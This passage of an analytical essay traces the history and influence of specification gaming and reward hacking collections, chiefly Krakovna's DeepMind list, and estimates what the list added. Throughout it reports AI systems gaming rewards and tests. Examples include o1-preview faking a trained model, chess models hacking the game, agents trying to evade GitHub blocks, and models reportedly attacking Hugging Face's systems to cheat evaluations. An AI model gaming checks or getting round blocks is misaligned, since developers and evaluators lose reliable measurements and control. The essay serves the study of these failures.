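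Krakovna and colleagues' example of welcome ingenuity is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a win still counts when the way it was achieved is surprising. Krakovna and colleagues placed Move 37 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of a spectrum and conceded that they had no objective way to distinguish the kinds of solution along it. On this view, the admiration for creativity in the anthology and OpenAI's worry about faulty rewards are compatible, because how good the outcome is depends on the specification.

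The essay's main example is more complicated than it appears. Popov and colleagues, whose paper Gwern quotes at length, could not train the arm on the full task by rewarding only the finished stack. They added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. In one version, the agent received 0.25 for grasping the first brick and 1.0 for completing the stack. They ran into several unexpected failures while designing these rewards. In one, the agent held on to the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. In another, the agent flipped the brick because they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick.

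Krakovna and colleagues treat the flipped brick as a case where the designer described the final outcome badly. By Popov's account, it was a shaping error, because the faulty reward was for grasping and the finished stack had a separate reward. If the faulty version used the values above, the reward for stacking was four times the reward for grasping, so the agent that flipped the brick missed the highest available score. Under Irpan's strict definition, the agent was stuck and had not hacked its reward. The case still counts as specification gaming, because the agent received a reward for grasping without grasping anything.

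Shaping does not have to distort a task. Krakovna and colleagues mention that it can change the best strategy unless it is "potential-based", a condition they do not explain. The designer assigns every state a number, its potential Φ, and pays the agent

γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

for each move, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, the payments around any closed loop add up to zero, because the agent pays back on the return trip whatever it gained on the way out.

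The arrow tiles in the miniature boat race break this rule. The agent gains 3 points by entering a tile clockwise and loses nothing by backing out, so it gains 3 points each time it goes back and forth. A 3-point penalty for backing out would remove this gain. But a complete lap is also a closed loop, so potential-based shaping would give no net reward for it either, and the designer would still need a separate reward for finishing laps.

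The essay names two further causes. One is that a reward learned from human feedback may be wrong, as it was for the arm that blocked the camera. The designer can correct it with more feedback. The other is simulator bugs, which agents exploit. One simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

Krakovna and colleagues argued that simulator bugs are relevant to the real world because the underlying failure is a false assumption, often one that the designer never noticed making. Someone who asks an AI system to optimize traffic, for example, might assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. This example was hypothetical in 2020, but later events support the concern. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks,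 apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

### Goal misgeneralization

The 2020 essay uses "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. This breadth became a problem once researchers wanted to discuss failures in which the reward was correct. Some had already noticed that a trained system might learn a different goal even if its implemented specification was exactly what the designer wanted.

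Shah and colleagues separated such cases from specification gaming in 2022 and called them goal misgeneralization. In one of their experiments, an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and lost reward for the wrong order. It trained alongside an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, and lost reward.

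A system that games its specification scores well but disappoints its designer, whereas the agent that followed the bad partner did poorly even by the stated objective. To fix this, its designers would have had to change its training, for example by including unreliable partners.

The distinction makes one of the anthology's cases in DeepMind's table hard to place. Researchers rewarded evolved neural networks for eating food and punished them for eating poison, but always presented the two alternately. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected. They treated each item as the opposite of the one before. The researchers solved the problem by randomizing the order. The networks gamed the task specification if it included the order of presentation. If the specification was only the reward, it was correct, and the networks had learned a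 rule that failed when the order changed, which is closer to goal misgeneralization.

### Which name lasted

By 2026, "reward hacking" was clearly the more common name in technical work on language models. Rogero's review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, cites 22 works from 2025 and 2026. Seven of them have "reward hacking" in the title, and none has "specification gaming". The only work it cites with "specification gaming" in the title is the 2020 essay, which Rogero uses as a source of early examples.

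This count exaggerates the difference, since a review of reward hacking tends to cite works that use the phrase. But the seven titles come from several groups, including the AI company Anthropic, the evaluation organization METR and the coding-tool company Cursor. Jonathan Uesato, who co-wrote DeepMind's essay on specification gaming, also co-wrote one of the seven, a 2025 paper on how reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour.

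Usage was already mixed in 2022, when *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* used "gaming" in its title, as in DeepMind's older term, but "reward hacking" in its text. Hasegawa-Johnson also uses "reward hacking", the more common name, in a University of Illinois lecture for computer science students. The lecture, *Reward Hacking*, covers AI that lies and cheats, as well as mathematical models of the problem.

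The term "specification gaming" has lasted better in introductory material. Broadview Press lists it as a discussion theme in its 2025 case study, and CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, has a section on it. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reproduces a diagram from the 2020 essay in its textbook but warns of "reward hacking or reward tampering" in the accompanying text.

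One likely reason for the change of name is that the systems changed. Krakovna needed a name that would cover evolutionary algorithms, whereas a name that mentions reward suits most of the recent cases because developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning.

The idea behind DeepMind's term has fared better than the term itself. Rogero defines reward hacking as an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but is not the intended behaviour, which is nearly what Krakovna meant by specification gaming. OpenAI deserves some of the credit for what it had published in 2016.

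Krakovna has been less successful at keeping the category narrow. Rogero counts a pneumonia detector as an example of reward hacking because it learned to recognize scans from hospitals with more pneumonia. Gwern would class that as biased data, and Krakovna seems to have removed a similar case from her table.

Users can tell a language model what they want, whereas the agents in the 2017 gridworlds could learn what their designers wanted only from the reward. Rogero reproduces figures from a 2025 METR test in which a model hacked its reward in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was 95% when METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, and 70% when METR told it not to reward hack. The differences between prompts may be partly due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

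## Who read and used each collection

Most of the first readers of DeepMind's list already knew about specification gaming. Krakovna cross-posted the announcement to LessWrong in April 2018. One commenter there had not known about CycleGAN, a program that converts one kind of image into another, and planned to look into it. Another thought the list would help with sorting such failures into types, and linked to their own older essay about why measurement is hard. This commenter was probably David Manheim, who cited the list in a paper a year later.

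Tom Simonite brought the list to a general audience that August with an article in Wired, "When Bots Teach Themselves to Cheat". He quoted Krakovna of DeepMind, Olsson of Google and the anthology's Jeff Clune, of Uber. Clune told him, "Your job is to coach the system." Simonite pointed out that DeepMind had considered using AI to save energy on an electric grid, and warned that a neural network given that goal could cause a blackout. Krakovna's job at DeepMind connected her list of game exploits to this possible use of AI.

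Other sites also repeated the jokes in Wired's sidebar, which included the mistaken story about Elite Dangerous. The blog post *Don't teach AI to fish* (2018) takes its title from Simonite's line about an algorithm that might drain the lake, and reproduces the item about the species that ate its children. Boing Boing's *There's something eerie about bots that teach themselves to cheat* (2018), published on 8 August, has a title that echoes Wired's. One Boing Boing reader described an experiment in which software organisms reached impossibly high scores, but couldn't find the reference. Krakovna's source links could have helped the reader find it, if the story was in the table.

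### November 2018

The list drew a bigger burst of attention in November, after Jim Crawford, who made the *Frog Fractions* puzzle games, shared it on Twitter. Other game developers and journalists shared it too. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* begins with an OpenAI contest in which an agent playing *Sonic the Hedgehog* slipped through walls in the water levels to finish sooner. The writer introduces Krakovna as a DeepMind researcher and ends with DeepMind's work on the strategy game *StarCraft II*, hoping its program won't learn to cheat.

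Kotaku's writer also looked beyond the table's short descriptions. The article names the three researchers behind the Qbert agent and adds that human players had reproduced the glitch with software tools. Other details are less accurate. The writer thought that Murphy's Tetris program was chasing a high score and that every example on the list involved a reinforcement learning agent. But Krakovna had also named evolutionary algorithms, and one of the article's examples came from one.

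Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* appeared on 11 November 2018 on a site for people who build and modify electronics. It describes the table as a "master list of scholarly references", though the table also cites a tweet and YouTube videos. The writer adopted Krakovna's term and explained it with the example of a child who agrees to go to bed but doesn't sleep. The article seems to focus on the definition and the sources, since it calls Krakovna only "Victoria" and doesn't mention DeepMind.

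Some writers shared the list just for its humor. Jason Kottke's *How AI Agents Cheat* (2018) calls the table "this spreadsheet", names neither Krakovna nor DeepMind, and quotes four rows. It also includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips. Boing Boing's *A catalog of ingenious cheats developed by machine-learning systems* (2018) credits Kottke for finding the list, names Krakovna but not DeepMind, and quotes eight rows. On the same day, Michael Tsai's *How AI Agents Cheat* (2018) shared Kottke's post without the four rows, so its only example was the AI that paused Tetris to avoid losing.

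The table's examples were easy to share because a row was still funny when pasted into a post. One of the four examples Kottke chose was the Road Runner agent that killed itself to avoid losing. It is funny even though the row doesn't include the agent's reward. A Boing Boing reader asked whether people were now pushing AI as hard as they push students.

Hackaday, Kottke and Boing Boing all used the mushroom classifier that relied on the order of its examples and the skin-lesion classifier that relied on rulers. These were poor choices because both illustrate biased data more than a badly stated objective. One Boing Boing reader thought about the ruler "a lot". Some people may therefore have remembered the list for biased data, which Gwern considered the less important problem.

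| Article | Date in 2018 | Names Krakovna | Names DeepMind | Main appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | August | Yes | Yes | Researchers' warnings, with jokes in a sidebar |
| Kotaku | November | Yes | Yes | Stories about video games |
| Hackaday | 11 November | First name only | No | The definition and the sources |
| Kottke | By 12 November | No | No | Jokes copied from the table |
| Boing Boing | 12 November | Yes | No | Jokes copied from the table |

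Three of the five articles don't mention DeepMind, so the list could spread without the company's name. The name may still have helped earlier, if Crawford or the people he got the list from paid more attention to it because a DeepMind researcher had made it. The five articles are weaker evidence of wide interest than five independent articles would be, because some of the writers were copying one another.

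The safety engineers on Rob Alexander's mailing list had a more serious discussion between 10 and 12 November, probably about the same table. Peter Ladkin objected that nobody had linked this kind of "AI safety" with harm to people or the environment, which is what safety engineers try to prevent. Olwen Morgan replied that the field could deal with AI in critical systems only by gaining experience of what goes wrong, and that engineers would struggle even to classify the failures seen so far.

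Dariusz Walter then imagined a safety rule that defined harm by the readings of a thermal sensor. A system could satisfy it by killing somebody and keeping the body at the right temperature in a slow cooker. Alexander related the discussion to a distinction on DeepMind's safety blog between the "ideal" specification, which is what the designer wants, and the "revealed" one, which is what the system actually does. These engineers used the cases to think about rules in their own profession, which is stronger evidence of influence than a repost.

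This was probably also the burst of attention that, according to a comment in a second forum thread (most likely by Krakovna), brought the list new submissions.

### The LessWrong vote

DeepMind's list came ninth among the 20 AI posts in the vote on 2018 posts, according to *2018 Review*, and did not make the top 15 of all 75 posts. The winner, with 209 points, was a theoretical essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

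The ninth-place ranking is only approximate. Only 59 of the 430 eligible voters took part, and the median post received votes from 17 people. Each voter had 500 points to allocate, and a strong vote required disproportionately more points than a weak one. One person used 465 points on a single vote of −30 against another post. In *2018 Review*, Ben Pace, one of the organizers, estimated that one voter with very strong feelings could change a post's score by 10 to 15 points, enough to move it about ten places. The voting page also did not shuffle the posts for the first half of the voting period, so those near the top got more votes.

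The organizers included Krakovna's announcement in the book of 41 essays that Gasarch later reviewed, a clear sign that LessWrong's most active members valued the announcement. But these members were voting on it alongside essays on AI theory and rationality, so the vote doesn't show whether they found it more useful than the anthology or Gwern's list.

### How the other collections reached readers

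Improbable Research, which covers science that makes people laugh, wrote about the anthology before Wired did. It picked out a story about NERO, a game in which players train evolving robots. Players were encouraged to put up walls so that the robots would learn to go round them. Instead, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a bug in the game engine and let them walk up the walls, and the developers had to fix the bug.

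In November, Kotaku retold the same story, calling it "an especially deep cut from Krakovna's database" and not mentioning the anthology. It set the story in one particular match, though the robots had evolved the wiggle consistently, and left out the repair. Some readers thus got the anthology's material through DeepMind's list without knowing where it came from.

Janelle Shane's blog introduced the anthology's stories to people who would not have read the paper, but neither she nor Gwern seems to have published readership figures for the relevant pages. The clearest evidence of their readership is the credits in Krakovna's table, which show that other compilers used their work. In their 2020 essay, Krakovna and colleagues also acknowledged drawing on existing lists. A copy of the essay kept by Longterm Wiki shows that this acknowledgement links to the anthology and to Gwern's page, so DeepMind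 was directing its readers to both.

OpenAI's boat-racing example depended less on other collections to become known. OpenAI was a well-known company, and it had published the example with a video more than a year before DeepMind's list appeared. Presenters were already using the video by early 2018, and writers could cite OpenAI's post directly.

### What later writers cited

Five later works show how writers divided credit among the collections. This small sample was chosen because the works discuss specification gaming or reward hacking, so it can't show how often researchers in general cite each collection.

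Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, made the fullest use of DeepMind's list. He quoted Krakovna's definition and described several of her examples, including the flipped block, the empty list that passed as sorted and a robot arm that moved a table instead of the object on it. He credited her for the list and cited each example's original source. The source for the moving table appears to be a software bug report, which he probably would not have found without her list.

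Krakovna's examples take up only one paragraph of Manheim's paper. They strengthen the introduction, but his five categories of failure don't depend on them. Manheim was writing about failures caused by several AI systems interacting, and he took his own evidence from elsewhere. In one of his cases, two automated sellers on Amazon kept setting prices in response to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

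Tim Rudner and Helen Toner wrote CSET's brief for policymakers in December 2021. They cited OpenAI for the boat and the anthology for the tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents. The anthology was also their source for robots that exploited simulator bugs, along with the original hide-and-seek research. They used DeepMind's list only as further reading, directing readers to Krakovna's personal blog "for more examples".

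Rudner and Toner also told the story of the trash-making dolphins, which is on Gwern's list, but cited a Guardian article for it. They may have found the article through Gwern or already known the story, and the endnote doesn't show which.

The same uncertainty affects Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, who cited no collection at all. They described reward hacking as widely observed and supported this with original research papers. Several of those papers are also the sources of cases in the collections:

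- Gwern's list includes the hide-and-seek games and the agent that stayed on one floor of Elevator Action.
- Irpan's essay includes the summarizer that wrote broken fragments.
- DeepMind's table includes the Private Eye agent that exploited a learned reward.

Their boat race is the miniature version that Leike and colleagues built in 2017, not OpenAI's original.

Rogero's 2026 review gives DeepMind more credit than it earned. The review introduces the early examples as "chronicled by researchers at DeepMind" and cites the 2020 essay for them. One of these examples is the boat, but the review doesn't mention that OpenAI trained the agent and published the case. DeepMind's essay collected several well-known cases, so a writer could cite it for all of them.

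Clawdemy's *References*, a reading list for an online course, credits OpenAI for the boat example. It also recommends DeepMind's list as "the field's go-to catalog", but links to the 2020 essay about it. Longterm Wiki similarly describes the essay as a living list that DeepMind researchers maintain. Many people apparently no longer distinguish the list from the essay.

| Work | DeepMind's list or essay | OpenAI's boat post | The anthology | Original experiments |
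|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim, 2019 | The list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CSET, 2021 | The list, for further examples | Yes | Yes | One |
| Pan and colleagues, 2022 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rogero, 2026 | The essay | No | No | Not for the early cases |
| Clawdemy, undated | The list, with a link to the essay | Yes | No | No |

Four of the five credit DeepMind's list or essay, three credit OpenAI's post and two credit the anthology. None appears to credit Gwern, Armstrong or Irpan for the examples. People who use DeepMind's work as a reference can find the community lists through its links, but they usually credit DeepMind rather than those lists.

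### Attention and effect

Reposts, votes and citations show that people noticed a collection, but the collection has an effect only if someone then does something differently, such as designing a new experiment or checking a reward function more carefully.

The clearest effect on research came from OpenAI's boat example. Within a year, Leike and colleagues had turned it into one of their test worlds so that other researchers could reproduce the failure. Pan and colleagues cited that test world five years later. This work began before DeepMind's list existed, although Krakovna helped build the test world.

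Pan and colleagues also gathered experimental evidence, which a list of anecdotes could not supply. They wrote nine faulty reward functions for four simulated tasks, then varied the size of the neural networks and other aspects of the agents' abilities. Five of the nine functions led to worse results by the true measure, and in four of those five the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once the network was large enough.

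In one traffic task, Pan and colleagues wanted short journey times but rewarded high average speed. A car controlled by a smaller network joined the highway and slowed the others slightly. A larger network stopped its car on the ramp, which kept the highway moving and raised the average speed but left the people in that car stuck. DeepMind had argued in its 2020 essay that better algorithms could make a faulty objective more harmful, and this experiment was an example. But Pan and colleagues don't cite the essay, so there is no sign that it prompted their work.

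The evidence for effects on policy is weaker. Rudner and Toner told policymakers to ask what objective a system has and what perverse behaviour that objective might encourage, and used the amusing cases to explain why. They treated simulator exploits as a problem for engineers, who usually catch them before anyone uses the system. They were more worried about failures that become obvious only after long or widespread use, such as a system recommending extremist videos because they keep people watching. Their brief doesn't show that any policymaker asked these questions.

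Some practitioners connected the cases with their own work. One Hackaday reader was applying for a job in medical image analysis and expected the examples to make for an interesting interview. Another had trained a network to find basketballs in photographs, and it had learned to guess the top middle because many of the photos showed people dunking. Neither reader said whether they changed anything as a result of reading the examples.

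Developers now take reward hacking seriously, probably because of recent measurements and incidents rather than the old collections. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of programming problems. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as known answers that Claude had retrieved rather than worked out. A company can use a figure like that to decide whether its tests need fixing, while an anecdote from the old collections, such as the one about a boat, can only suggest that it should check.

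Some of the people who now run such audits may have first learned about the problem from Krakovna's table or OpenAI's video. Citation counts can't show this, because researchers seldom cite what first interested them in a subject. In these counts, a passing recommendation for further reading also counts as much as Manheim's careful use of the list. Citations of one piece of work can also be split between two publications, as DeepMind's are between the 2018 post and the 2020 essay, and the anthology's are between the preprint and the journal article.

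Better evidence would come from asking researchers where they first came across these cases and what they did next. Krakovna did something similar in her retrospective, where she invited readers to describe how they used the list. The most specific answer was about explaining AI risk in conversation, a real effect that citation counts don't measure.

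## What would probably have existed without DeepMind's list

Krakovna's table helped some readers explain AI risk and gave others material for articles. Without it, they might have used something else. Three alternatives cover most of the possibilities: Krakovna could have made the list while working for another employer, someone else could have made a master list later, or readers could have had only the separate collections.

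### Krakovna makes the list elsewhere

Krakovna announced the list on a personal blog. The list consisted of an online spreadsheet and a form, which anyone can set up for free. In December 2019, she estimated that it had taken ten hours of work. Over about 20 months, that averages roughly half an hour a month, which she could have fitted around almost any job.

She also cared about the subject before she joined DeepMind. In 2014 she co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she spoke for herself and not for DeepMind, and her comments suggest why she would collect examples. She put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 15 years at around 10%. Roughly 40% of her view of AI risk came from empirical examples and the rest from conceptual arguments.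 She considered the evidence for specification gaming strong, partly because there were more than 70 examples by then. The interview came after the list, though, so making the list may have shaped these views.

The main reason for doubt is that Krakovna's work at DeepMind led so directly to the list. Leike and colleagues released their test worlds, which included reward gaming as one of the problems, in November 2017, and Krakovna published a collection of real cases less than five months later. If she had worked on another part of AI safety, she might not have noticed that the examples were scattered. Olsson and Irpan worked at Google, which had the same parent company as DeepMind, and this may have made it easier to ask for Olsson's private collection. But that collection seems to have mattered little, because both entries that credit Olsson describe cases on public lists.

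There may be a three-in-four chance that Krakovna would have made much the same list at about the same time without DeepMind. That figure is a guess, but a much lower one would be hard to defend, because the list needed so little from an employer.

### Credit for the person and for the company

If Krakovna would probably have made the list without DeepMind, she deserves more credit for its existence than the company does. DeepMind may still have improved the list or brought it more readers.

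Paid time can't have mattered much for ten hours of work, and it is unclear whether Krakovna did the work during office hours. Colleagues helped more, since people who co-wrote the 2020 essay with her supplied about 11% of the entries in *Specification Gaming Examples*. In one of Leike's entries, a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward came from a classifier trained to recognize pictures of the finished task. The robot moved its arm in a way that was absent from the classifier's training data, and the classifier assigned a 100% probability of success although the object was not on the marker. Researchers at Berkeley had described this on a public blog, so Krakovna could have learned of it without working alongside Leike.

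It is harder to judge how much DeepMind's name mattered. The name gave journalists an easy reason to trust a spreadsheet by someone they didn't know, but the list also spread through articles that didn't mention DeepMind.

DeepMind's clearest contribution is the 2020 essay. Krakovna wrote it with eight other researchers, and they thanked three people for custom figures and two more for feedback. Krakovna could have explained the same ideas elsewhere, but probably with less help and on a less prominent website.

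The essay also made the list look more like DeepMind's work. The nine researchers wrote that "we have collected around 60 examples so far", though they acknowledged existing lists and outside contributors in the same sentence. Later writers who credit DeepMind for the early cases are therefore giving the company some credit that belongs to Krakovna and to the compilers before her.

### Someone else makes a master list

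If Krakovna had never made the list, an expanded version of Gwern's would most likely have taken its place. Gwern wanted true stories that AI safety researchers could use, and he already had many of the cases, including some that are missing from the copy of DeepMind's table. In one of these, Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon and penalized it for losing battles. After a loss, the agent did not press the button to continue, presumably because the penalty came only once the game moved on.

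Gwern put less effort into making his list easy to find. In a 2026 copy of his page, the cases still come at the end of the essay about tanks, and their introduction still names only the anthology as a comprehensive list. He might have given the cases their own page if readers had kept asking for one, but he had not done so by April 2018.

Olsson was interested in the subject and had a private collection of examples, but she gave examples to Krakovna instead of publishing a list herself.

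Armstrong had a motive much like Krakovna's, since he offered the cases in *Examples of AI's behaving badly* to get people thinking about how AIs could misbehave. But he did not follow the subject closely. When he wrote about the anthology in *The many ways AIs behave badly*, a commenter replied that they had posted the same paper on the forum a month earlier, which Armstrong had not seen. He also seemed content to refer readers to Krakovna's list.

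The anthology's organizers had the most material, including dozens of unused submissions. But they were interested in digital evolution, so they had little reason to start collecting reinforcement-learning cases.

AI Impacts came closest to starting a rival list. Its February 2018 page had a suitable title and a heading for the list, which the group called "highly incomplete". The surviving copy has no entries under that heading. The entries may have disappeared when the page moved to its present site, but there is no sign that anyone maintained the list.

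Each of these five candidates was unlikely to make a master list in any given year, but one of them might well have done so eventually. If each had an independent 10% chance per year, the chance that none made one within a year would be 0.9⁵, or 59%, and a replacement would become more likely than not after about 16 months. If each had a 5% chance, that would take about 32 months.

The wait could have been longer, because each candidate could see the others' collections and assume that somebody else would merge them. More than ten years passed, for example, before somebody organized the anthology.

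### Only the separate collections

A reader in 2019 would still have had plenty of examples. The anthology, Gwern's page and Irpan's essay were free online. OpenAI had published the boat race as a by-product of experiments with Universe, its software for training and measuring agents, so that case did not depend on any list. Janelle Shane's 2019 book also retold some of the anthology's stories.

Without a single place to look, readers would have had to go through at least two collections to find most of the evolutionary and reinforcement-learning cases, and set aside the stories that were surprising but not specification gaming. This would have mattered little to someone who needed three examples for a talk, but more to a researcher who wanted to sort the failures into types, or to anyone facing a sceptic who thought each loophole was an isolated mistake.

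Some new cases would also have been harder to find. DeepMind's table includes two from 2019 that are not on Gwern's list. In one, a programmer's rebuilt version of DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to pass forever if passing was allowed. In the other, an agent called Go-Explore, playing Montezuma's Revenge, found a sequence of actions that kept it in the treasure room, where it could collect unlimited points instead of moving to the next level. Anonymous contributors submitted both through Krakovna's form. Without the form, they could have written to Gwern, but many people who would fill in a form would not write to a stranger.

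### Who collected the language-model cases

Later events are a partial test of how easily someone else would have compiled such a list. By 2024, language models had begun to cheat on tests and coding tasks, and someone needed to collect these cases too.

DeepMind's list included some early language-model examples. *Goal Misgeneralisation*, a text version of the list, includes cases from 2023 involving Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Krakovna told AI Impacts that, with language models, deciding whether something is specification gaming or just a lack of ability is a judgment call. The list had grown slowly, from around 60 examples in 2020 to the 70 or so she mentioned in that interview, and other people made most of the new collections.

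An early one was *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, which was on LessWrong by 29 April 2025. It describes six cases and links to five more. In one, the evaluation organization METR asked models to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the script did. After a few failed attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview made the script copy an existing model and add random noise so that it looked trained. In another, Sakana AI built an agent to speed up code for graphics chips, and the agent's code reused memory that already contained the right answer. Sakana did not notice, and outside researchers found the trick after the release.

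The LessWrong post appeared within four months of two of the reports it collected. Both are among several outside evaluations, all dated 2025, that Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) lists as having reported such behaviour. One is METR's test of OpenAI's o3. The other is *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, in which Palisade Research told models to beat a chess engine, and o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the game instead of playing. The post's author also planned to keep an up-to-date list in a shared document, much as Krakovna had done.

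More collections appeared in 2026. METR made one, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for a risk report and has continued to update it. So far it lists 44 incidents in which AI agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and METR rates each one for overreach and deception.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has far more cases, but they were checked less. It presents 3,607 complaints from public posts. A language model sorted the complaints into categories, and nobody verified them. Only 217 are labeled "reward hacking". A LessWrong post with the same title announced the website in July 2026, and its leading example was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models that month.

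Rogero's report followed in September. Rogero used the cases in it to argue for general claims, such as that AI agents often look for another way to cheat when a developer blocks an easy one. For example, Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and its agents tried to get round the block with other commands. Rogero also compared studies of whether more capable models cheat more often, and found mixed results. One of the report's cases would have suited the 2018 table. OpenAI had rewarded a model for answers in the style of a "Nerdy" persona, but the reward also favoured answers that mentioned goblins, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning them.

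The closest parallel to Krakovna's work came in October 2026, when Quan, Opryshko and colleagues combined parts of eleven public datasets in *RH-Detect*. The datasets used different labels and formats, so they put the material into one format, sorted it into six categories and recorded where each item came from. Eight of the eleven datasets date from 2025 or 2026, so the merger came within two years of most of them. The result has 92,761 rows and is mainly meant to test whether AI models can detect reward hacking, which a table of 62 anecdotes would be far too small to do.

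This suggests that people merge scattered collections when enough others need them. It is weak evidence about 2018, however, because the field was much smaller then and failures such as a boat going in circles did little harm to anyone. Evaluators, AI companies and coding-tool companies now depend on tests that models may cheat on. Governments have an interest too, and NIST, the US standards agency, has warned that cheating can undermine evaluations.

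The delay could depend heavily on the size of the field. Suppose the wait for a collection is inversely proportional to the number of people who might make one. If 20 times as many people could have made one in 2025 as in 2018, a four-month wait in 2025 corresponds to 80 months in 2018. If only five times as many could have, it corresponds to 20 months.

Cases also became much easier to obtain. Krakovna had to wait for researchers to report accidents, whereas *Terminal Wrench* (2026) asked models to look for ways of passing tests without doing the work. In more than 40,000 trials on 1,860 tasks, it confirmed that models could cheat on 331. Naturally occurring cases may become rarer again, since *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

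The later compilers also had earlier work to build on. Palisade used DeepMind's term in its title, and Rogero began with cases from DeepMind's essay, so their speed does not show how quickly anyone would have acted without Krakovna's list.

### An illustrative estimate

A simple calculation can show how much the list added if somebody else would have made an equally good one later. It covers the seven years from April 2018 to April 2025, when the LessWrong post on newer cases was online, and assumes that people used DeepMind's list at a steady rate throughout. The other assumptions are:

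- The replacement appears after 18 months, a little longer than the 16 months calculated above.
- Until then, half of the list's readers find no other collection and lose the whole benefit. This is a guess.
- The other half find existing collections with 70% of the entries, and so lose 30% of the benefit. At least 29 of the 40 older cases in the table appear in another collection, which is slightly more than 70%.

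The average loss before the replacement appears is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.3), or 65% of the benefit. Over 18 months, that equals losing the list completely for 11.7 months, or 14% of the seven years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range tried | Equivalent months lost | Share of seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before a replacement | 6 to 60 months | 3.9 to 39 | 5% to 46% |
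| Readers who find no other collection | 20% to 80% | 7.9 to 15.5 | 9% to 18% |
| Entries available in other collections | 90% to 50% | 9.9 to 13.5 | 12% to 16% |

The result depends most on the delay before a replacement appeared, and least on the overlap between the lists, which is the easiest to count. If nobody had ever made a replacement, the loss would be 65% of the benefit over the whole seven years. The delay is also the hardest of the three to estimate. Several people were writing up such cases in early 2018, which suggests a short wait, but the anthology's slow start suggests a long one.

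Use probably wasn't steady, since much of the press coverage came in the first eight months. If half the use fell within the first 18 months, the list's contribution would rise to about a third. But a later list might have had its own burst of attention, which would lower that figure. A replacement that was a tenth less useful than Krakovna's list for the remaining 66 months would add another 6.6 months to the loss.

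These figures are for a world in which Krakovna never made the list, so DeepMind's own contribution needs a separate calculation. If there was a three-in-four chance that she would have made the list elsewhere, the company gets credit for only a quarter of the 11.7 months, or about three. If a list made elsewhere would also have lost a tenth of its readers without DeepMind's name, and those readers would have found nothing else, that adds about six months. On these assumptions, the company contributed more by attracting readers than by making the list possible, and the 2020 essay would add to its contribution.
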